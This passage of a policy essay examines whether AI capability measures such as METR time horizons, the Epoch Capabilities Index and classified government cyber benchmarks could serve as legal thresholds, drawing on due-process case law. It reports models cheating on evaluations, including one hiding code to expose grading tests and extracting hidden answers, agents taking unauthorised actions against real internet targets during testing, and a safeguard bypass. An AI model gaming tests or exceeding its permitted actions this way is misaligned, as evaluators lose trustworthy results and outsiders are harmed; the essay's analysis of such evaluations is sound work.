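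A propensity test can show that a model is above a capability threshold, because a model that completes an attack nobody asked for is able to carry it out. A low rate of such attacks doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, since it may not have attempted everything it is able to do.

### How ready the institutes are

Voluntary access works partly because the results carry few legal consequences. If a high score brought burdensome duties, a developer that expected to score high could decline the test. A statute would therefore have to replace voluntary access with a power to require it, like the one the AI Office has.

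The timing would also have to change if the law set a condition on release. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI said AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

AISI documents its testing well. It publishes much of its testing software, including a tool that keeps running a test where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. That would suit a law that requires more runs near the threshold. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It also reported that the models, when questioned, often described what they had done as allowed. A legal test would therefore need people or reliable software to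 examine each successful run before it counted.

Government tests can also harm outsiders. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that on 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full ability, and no model had escaped. AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy. A law that required such tests should set minimum security for them and specify who compensates any victims.

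Staffing is harder to judge. AISI reported more than 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024, a figure too old to show what it can handle now. CAISI's count of 40 evaluations is more recent, but it doesn't show how thorough they were or whether CAISI used the same procedure each time. The White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and his successor, Chris Fall, was gone by August.

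### The halt on CAISI's reports

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times). CAISI continued to test models internally. In August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department for the reasons, but his letter (Khanna, 2026) cites public reporting and so doesn't independently confirm the instruction.

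The halt was either partial or temporary, because in July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the centre's new name, also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The developers had already made both models public. It is unclear whether officials would let the centre publish a critical assessment of an unreleased American model.

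The administration has also declined to produce key papers on its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office.

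Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But if officials can hold back an assessment indefinitely, they can prevent a duty from applying to a favoured company. A statute could limit this power by setting a deadline for the agency to issue its finding and requiring it to publish at least the model's name, the version tested and whether the model crossed the threshold.

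## Task time horizons and composite capability indices as statutory metrics

Government institutes mostly test for one danger at a time, so a legislature that wanted a single number for a model's overall ability could use one from a private organisation. METR publishes time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate. Epoch AI publishes a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters already use both to track AI progress, and a bill could state a threshold of 16 hours or 160 points in one line.

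### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon with a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes a person about three seconds (picking the shell script out of four files). Another takes eight hours (making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster). To find these lengths, METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

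chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, since a task of length *h* gives a chance of one half. The slope *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. If the slope were 0.5 instead, the model's 80% horizon would drop from 30 minutes to seven and a half. A statute therefore has to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours.

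Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

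Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the measured rate depends on the years and tasks included. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks.

| Data period | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 166 to 240 days |
| 2019 to 2025 | Version 1.1, with original estimates for the oldest models | 196 days | Not given |
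| From 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| From 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| From 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | Not given |

Suppose the best model has a horizon of two hours and a legislature wants a duty to begin at 16 hours, which is three doublings away. The regulator has about 20 months to prepare if the horizon doubles every 207 days, but only about nine months if it doubles every 89 days.

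The new suite also gave different scores to the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio between them grew from 16 to 59. A law with a three-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 under the old suite and covered it under the new one.

### Where the tasks run out

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. METR (2026) had already called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. A regulator could use the suite to show that a model's time horizon exceeded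 four hours, but not to apply a 24-hour threshold.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When METR (2026) checked its estimates against real times in March, it calculated that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take four.

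That check accompanied the correction of a statistical mistake. The fitting method had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. Claude Opus 4.6 moved most, because it was closest to the end of the suite:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
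|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 hours |

In the last row, oddly, counting more successes lowers the score. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the curve had to be shallow to allow for those failures. A shallow curve falls slowly, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A law with a ten-hour threshold would have covered Opus 4.6, but would have exempted it if it had been more reliable on easy tasks.

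A statute could remove this oddity by requiring the same slope for all models. Once the slope is set, extra successes can only raise a model's horizon. METR found that this version also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the other versions it compared. Under this version, Opus 4.6's horizon would be a little over eight hours.

These differences are still smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, so legal thresholds of one working day and one working week would both fall inside it.

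METR has since extended the measure. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

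Longer tasks extend the range of time horizons a suite can measure, but timing dozens of experts on projects that last weeks is expensive. Open-ended tasks need human judges, who may disagree. A regulator that adopted the new suite would also have to convert any threshold it had set on the old one, and experience with version 1.1 suggests that different models would need different conversion factors.

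### Whose hours the statute means

METR's contractors know little about a project before they start on it. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. The models performed as expected from the contractors' times, so a statute should specify that task times be measured with people new to the task.

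Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. Almost all the tasks are scored automatically, few penalise mistakes, and none involves working with or against anyone else. The lack of opponents matters a good deal for a trigger concerned with hacking, because a defended network has people trying to stop the attack. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks, though performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

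Companies' own records suggest a large gap between benchmark results and performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. A legislature could compensate for a constant gap by setting its threshold 30 or 40 times higher, but with a growing gap, a correction that was right this year would be too small next year.

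OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so an average across such different jobs may not describe any of them well.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon three ways:

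| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

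A law with a 24-hour threshold would cover Sol under two of these rules but not under METR's standard one. If cheating counts as failure, a developer whose model is near the threshold benefits from leaving the cheating uncorrected. If it counts as success, the score partly measures skill at breaking the test, which is relevant to hacking but is weak evidence of whether the model can finish a long project. A sounder approach is to repair the faulty task, run it again, and issue no finding until enough long tasks have valid results.

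METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published text. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also does not publish a horizon for every model. In August 2026, its list of recent models without one included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, so a statute that relied on METR's published figures would have had no figure for those models.

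### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method behind Epoch AI's index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test, so they gave every model an ability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope is how sharply scores rise with ability. In the paper's units, GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 and OpenAI's earlier o1 has 2.28. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 should score about 68% and o1 about 41%.

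A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper therefore fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 index points.

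Saturated tests do little damage to the index. If the invented benchmark had a difficulty of only 0.5, GPT-5 and o1 should score 99.8% and 99.5%, which would give almost no indication of which was better. Harder benchmarks would then separate them. Results from models tested on both the old and the new benchmarks keep the scores on the same scale.

The index's scores are less certain at the top, where a law on frontier models would set its threshold. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. The estimated difficulties change when stronger models are added, which can also change the scores of models already on the list.

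### A threshold of 161.5

Suppose a statute covers every model that scores at least 161.5 on the index. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 in one table and 161.7 in a later one, so the statute would have begun to cover the model even though OpenAI had not changed it.

A small change in another model's estimated ability can produce a change of that size. If new data raised the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.03 of the paper's units and changed nothing else, the gap between the two anchors would narrow, and the rescaling would lift GPT-5.5 Pro from 161.3 to 161.7. OpenAI's legal duties would then depend on the estimated ability of a 2024 model from Anthropic. This example illustrates how the scale works and is not an account of what happened.

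The 0.4-point difference has almost no practical meaning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units, or 13 points, a year, so 0.4 points is about 11 days of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 0.4 points would be a difference of about 6% in task length. But the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' paper were within about 0.2 units, or five points, of one another, so any threshold near the frontier would separate companies with very similar products.

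Rounding doesn't solve the problem. If values are rounded to the nearest whole number, 161.3 becomes 161 and 161.7 becomes 162, so the model still crosses the threshold. Rounding to the nearest five would put both values at 160, but a model that moved from 162.4 to 162.6 would jump from 160 to 165.

A frozen edition works better. The statute, or a regulation under it, would name one edition of the index and fix the difficulty and slope of each benchmark. The regulator would then estimate a new model's ability from that model's own results, so nothing another company did could change that estimate. Once the best models came close to full marks on the edition's benchmarks, the regulator would have to link it to a new one.

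The law could also set a higher threshold for entering the duty than for leaving it. If a model came under the duty at 162.5 and left it only below 160.5, GPT-5.5 Pro would stay outside at both of its published scores, and a model already covered would stay covered at either score. The gap between the thresholds should be based on how much scores have moved between past editions. The paper's error bars aren't suitable for this because they show how far one estimate can shift before the overall fit gets 5% worse, not the probability that a model's true ability is within the range.

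Freezing the metric's edition and adding a margin for entry and exit would deal with most of the instability, but the score still would not measure danger.

### Whether general ability tracks danger

Ho and colleagues' paper comes closest to a direct comparison when it compares its ability estimates with METR's time horizons, since some of METR's tasks involve cybersecurity. Ability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so the index tracks horizons better than most single tests do. If horizons in the sample typically varied fourfold either side of the middle, an R² of 0.85 would still leave typical errors of about 1.7-fold.

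But most of METR's tasks are ordinary software work, so this mainly shows that one measure of general ability agrees with another. It doesn't show how well the index predicts success at attacking a network, and it provides no evidence about biological weapons.

Cyber ability may also grow at a different rate from software ability. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, cite doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. At those rates, software ability would grow about 11-fold in two years and cyber ability about 28-fold. A software threshold set to match a given level of hacking ability would then be off by a factor of about 2.6.

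Companies also train their models for different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a software benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and lower on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. A developer that concentrated on security work could likewise produce a model that was unusually good at hacking for its index score.

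A narrow biological model might have no score on the index. A model that designs proteins or DNA sequences can't answer mathematics questions or repair software, and Ho and colleagues leave out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A law based on the index would need a separate rule for such models, like the one in Executive Order 14110.

The opposite error is to treat a capable model as dangerous when it poses little danger in the field the law covers. If a developer removed hazardous biology from the training data, its model might still score 165 because of its ability in mathematics and coding. It would be reasonable to require that developer to test for biological risk, because the test could confirm that the removal had worked, but not to require the full set of biological safeguards on the basis of the index alone.

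### A threshold for the speed of progress

For AI that automates AI research, the general trend is part of the evidence. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates the development of its successors.) In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

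The central estimate is exactly at the threshold, and the range extends well to both sides. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

Much of this evidence came from a capability index. Naam reports that Anthropic's internal version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Zvi gives an earlier estimate of about 1.7, which increased when METR included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. A regulator that saw only public models would therefore have measured a smaller acceleration.

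The index can show that progress has sped up, but Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI caused the speed-up. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. A statute could avoid this dispute by setting its threshold on the rate of progress, whatever the cause, but it would then sometimes cover a company that had only bought more computers.

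Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Withholding it may be acceptable for a voluntary commitment, but would leave a competitor or a member of the public with little evidence for challenging a legal finding.

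### Rating the two measures

The ratings below apply to the measures as they stood in late 2026.

| Property | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Weak: mostly ordinary software work | Weak: an average of general benchmarks |
| Available in time | Fair: usually at least one to two weeks of testing | Fair: needs results on at least four benchmarks |
| Standard of elicitation | Poor: METR chooses and adjusts a harness for each model | Poor: many scores come from outside sources with different setups |
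| Agreement between testers | Unproven: most tasks are private | Good for the calculation, mixed for the scores that go into it |
| Resistance to manipulation | Poor while the treatment of cheating can change the result so much | Fair: a developer would have to lower several scores at once |
| Stability | Poor near the ceiling | Poor now, fair with a frozen edition |
| Known standard | Fair: hours are easy to understand, but developers can't see most tasks | Good: the formula and code are public |
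| Open to challenge | Fair: METR publishes its data and analysis code | Good: anyone can repeat the calculation |

The index does better on openness, which would matter in a dispute because a developer could rerun the calculation and show which benchmark had put its model over the threshold. Its independence is less clear, because Google DeepMind funded the work behind the paper and employs two of its authors, and any law on frontier models would regulate DeepMind's parent company. The public code reduces that concern, since others can check what the method does.

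Neither measure is good enough to justify requiring a particular safeguard. A frozen edition of the index could reasonably help select models for further testing, where a false alarm does little harm. A time horizon could do the same below about eight hours, but the best models passed that level in early 2026.

### Proposals to use them in law

Lawmakers have so far preferred other wording. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, does refer to capability. Fist and colleagues quote its test for internal models, which is whether a model "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research without prompting. The test gives no number of hours or points, and a regulator and a company could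 disagree about whether a speed-up of 1.3 times meets the "materially" standard.

Fist and colleagues want the government to specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, but they don't propose using time horizons or capability indices to set them. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of self-improvement. Time horizons and index scores would suit such a reporting duty, because even an imprecise figure would be useful to the regulator if the company also published its harness, its treatment of cheating and the figure's confidence interval.

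Leaving aside the legal limits on adopting a private body's measure, the index fits most naturally into European law. Developers can rebut the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the index was built to make such comparisons. A developer whose model scored 13 points below the best could argue that it was about a year behind, and an error of 0.4 points would hardly affect the argument. The Commission would still have to ask whether the model was equally far behind in hacking and biology.

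## Secret tests and the right to know the legal standard

Anyone can rerun the calculation behind Epoch AI's index, but the index has only a weak link to danger. Tests that measure danger more directly are harder to publish, and this leads to an argument against using them in law at all:

1. A law must let people find out what it requires of them.
2. A test of dangerous capability works only if its content stays secret, because developers can train on published tasks and some tasks would teach harmful methods.
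3. If the content of the test is secret, people can't find out what the law requires.
4. No working test of dangerous capability can therefore serve as a legal trigger.

The weakest step is the claim that secret content hides the standard. Students don't see the questions before a final exam, but they know the syllabus, the length of the paper and the pass mark. A regulator can likewise keep some parts of a test secret and publish the rest:

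| What the agency keeps secret | Reason for secrecy | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Developers could train on them, and some contain attack methods | The chance to run the exact test and find faulty tasks |
| Procedure (harness, budget, attempts, scoring) | Usually weak, unless the software itself contains an attack method | The chance to run a comparable test in advance |
| Threshold | It might show which attacks worry the government | Any reliable way to predict whether the duty applies |
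| Results | Details could help attackers or competitors | The chance to contest a finding about its own model |

Many test tasks need to stay secret because they might contain an unrepaired flaw in real software or the steps for growing a pathogen. But an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that the pass mark is 60% or that the budget is $300 per attempt.

### What Executive Order 14409 keeps secret

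The US government is making more than the test tasks secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The law firm Jenner & Block suggests in *New AI Executive Order* that this could signal a move away from the compute thresholds of earlier federal policy.

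The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that nobody outside the government can then catch a mistake.

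The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

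Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. This limits how agencies may read the order, but it doesn't remove their powers under other laws. It also weakens the legal objection to secrecy, because a developer that ignores the threshold breaks no rule.

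Voluntary terms can become hard to refuse in practice. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns that they may become an expected standard of care, and that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. In late June, OpenAI limited its new models to government-approved partners at the government's request.

### The unpublished framework

The framework met its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported the next day in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with selected companies. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, whereas the framework itself was unclassified but private.

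CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive", but outsiders have no way to check his opinion.

Some of this secrecy has reasonable arguments behind it. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Semafor adds that early knowledge of a model's hacking ability has strategic value for both attack and defence. Its columnist thinks the science is too young for the government to have much of a safety standard to hide, though he concedes that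 nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks and any weaknesses a model finds. They are less persuasive as reasons to hide a procedure the government has already shown to several companies. Competitors outside that group have to guess at rules their rivals have read. Hickok also notes that a participating company's engineers may not learn the threshold if they lack security clearance.

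The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, and the criteria for access to models, but expressly does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Even if Protect Democracy won everything it asked for, a developer still could not tell which models the government considers covered.

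The government answered on 30 October by withholding everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official index:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order that discusses legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 46 pages in all

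The government is withholding the framework itself partly under the exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with August, when an official reportedly acknowledged that the document was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or may consider only parts of it classified. As of early November, there was no sign that a court had ruled on these claims.

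### The export-control order against Anthropic

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration used a mandatory power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Protect Democracy alleges that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

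Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government did not publish its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Administration Regulations, issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for certain exports, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

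It is unclear whether the regulations reach that far. A model's weights are technology a company could export, but a customer abroad who uses the model over the internet never receives them. Dangerous answers might count as exported technology, but that would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking all foreign users. Rozenshtein points out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests existing law might not cover it.

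The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that the government already knew about. It also said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

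Neither account, as Rozenshtein reports them, includes a score or a level of ability that Anthropic's models had exceeded. He calls the letter "standardless". A company trying to avoid a similar order would not have known how strong its safeguards had to be, or whether the government would treat a competitor's equally capable model the same way.

The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners it did not name. On 30 June, the bureau lifted all controls on both models, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which cites CNBC. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, published by Transformer while the models were offline, criticised the administration for bypassing its own voluntary process.

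### Fair notice in American law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. The government must therefore give fair notice of what a law requires before it punishes anyone for breaking it. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired.

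A related doctrine makes a law void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to check the law in advance, and may be able to ask officials what it means.

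A secret threshold of 60% is precise, but it doesn't give companies fair notice. *General Electric v. EPA* (1995) shows how courts can separate a rule's validity from punishment for breaking it. The Environmental Protection Agency fined General Electric $25,000 over its handling of a toxic chemical. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulation but cancelled the fine because the company could not have worked out that reading beforehand.

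An agency could meet this requirement by telling a developer that its model is covered and starting the duty from that date. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a traveller challenged a secret federal directive on identification at airports. The appeals court read the directive privately and rejected his claim, partly because airline staff had told him his options and he faced no criminal penalty. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency similarly can't, in general, enforce an unpublished regulation against someone who didn't have actual and timely notice of it, although the Act exempts properly classified matters.

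Individual notice works for a duty such as adding safeguards before release. It works badly for a duty that should begin during training, such as protecting the weights, because the developer needs to know about it before the agency has tested the finished model. It also doesn't help other developers plan their own models.

To contest a decision, a company needs to know more than the outcome. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a company owned by two Chinese nationals challenged President Obama's order to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near restricted Navy airspace in Oregon. He had issued the order on national security grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government had taken the company's property without due process. It should first have given the company notice, access to the unclassified evidence and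 a chance to answer that evidence. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence.

If the same reasoning applied to a ban on releasing a model, the developer could ask for the unclassified part of the case against it. That right would help the developer little under a system like the one in Executive Order 14409, where the tasks, the threshold and perhaps the score are classified. A statute would have to specify which facts the agency must leave unclassified. In a genuine emergency, courts also allow the government to act before hearing objections, so the developer might get its hearing only after withdrawing the model.

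### Nuclear guards, teachers and breath tests

American nuclear plants already must meet a partly secret security standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each plant to be able to defend against a "design basis threat", an imagined attack. The public regulation describes the attackers as well trained and willing to die, with automatic weapons, explosives and possibly help from an insider. Details such as the number of attackers and the size of their bomb are secret. Plant staff with the necessary clearance know these details, and mock attacks test the defences without the guards knowing the plan.

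In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the regulation against complaints that it should have covered attacks from the air. The court did not have to decide whether an operator could be punished under a standard it had never seen, because the commission tells operators what they have to meet. This is easier with reactors than with AI because every reactor operator already has a licence, so the commission knows whom to tell. An AI agency may not know that a new developer exists until its model is finished.

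Houston's school district rated teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with predictions from software owned by the company SAS, and used the ratings when deciding which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district also said that correcting one teacher's data could change other teachers' scores, much as new data on one AI model can change other models' scores on a capability index.

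In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal trial court let the teachers' procedural due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. It rejected their other claims, and the parties settled before trial. The judge did not think SAS had to reveal its formula, but said that if due process required more openness than SAS would allow, the proper remedy was for the district to stop relying on the formula. A legislature that used a private company's secret benchmark as a legal trigger could lose that trigger for the same reason.

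*State v. Chun* (2008) shows how independent experts can examine secret material. Drivers in New Jersey challenged the reliability of a breath-testing device. The legal alcohol limit was public, but the device's source code belonged to its manufacturer, Dräger. The company eventually let independent software firms examine the code, and they found an error that could affect some tests with a third breath sample. The state's supreme court accepted the device as generally reliable, but required corrections and set conditions for using its results as evidence.

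The drivers needed someone competent who did not work for the police or the manufacturer to check the code for mistakes that might have affected them, but they did not need to read it themselves. The faulty tasks in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified showed that an AI developer could have just as good a reason to ask for such a check.

### Keeping only the tasks secret

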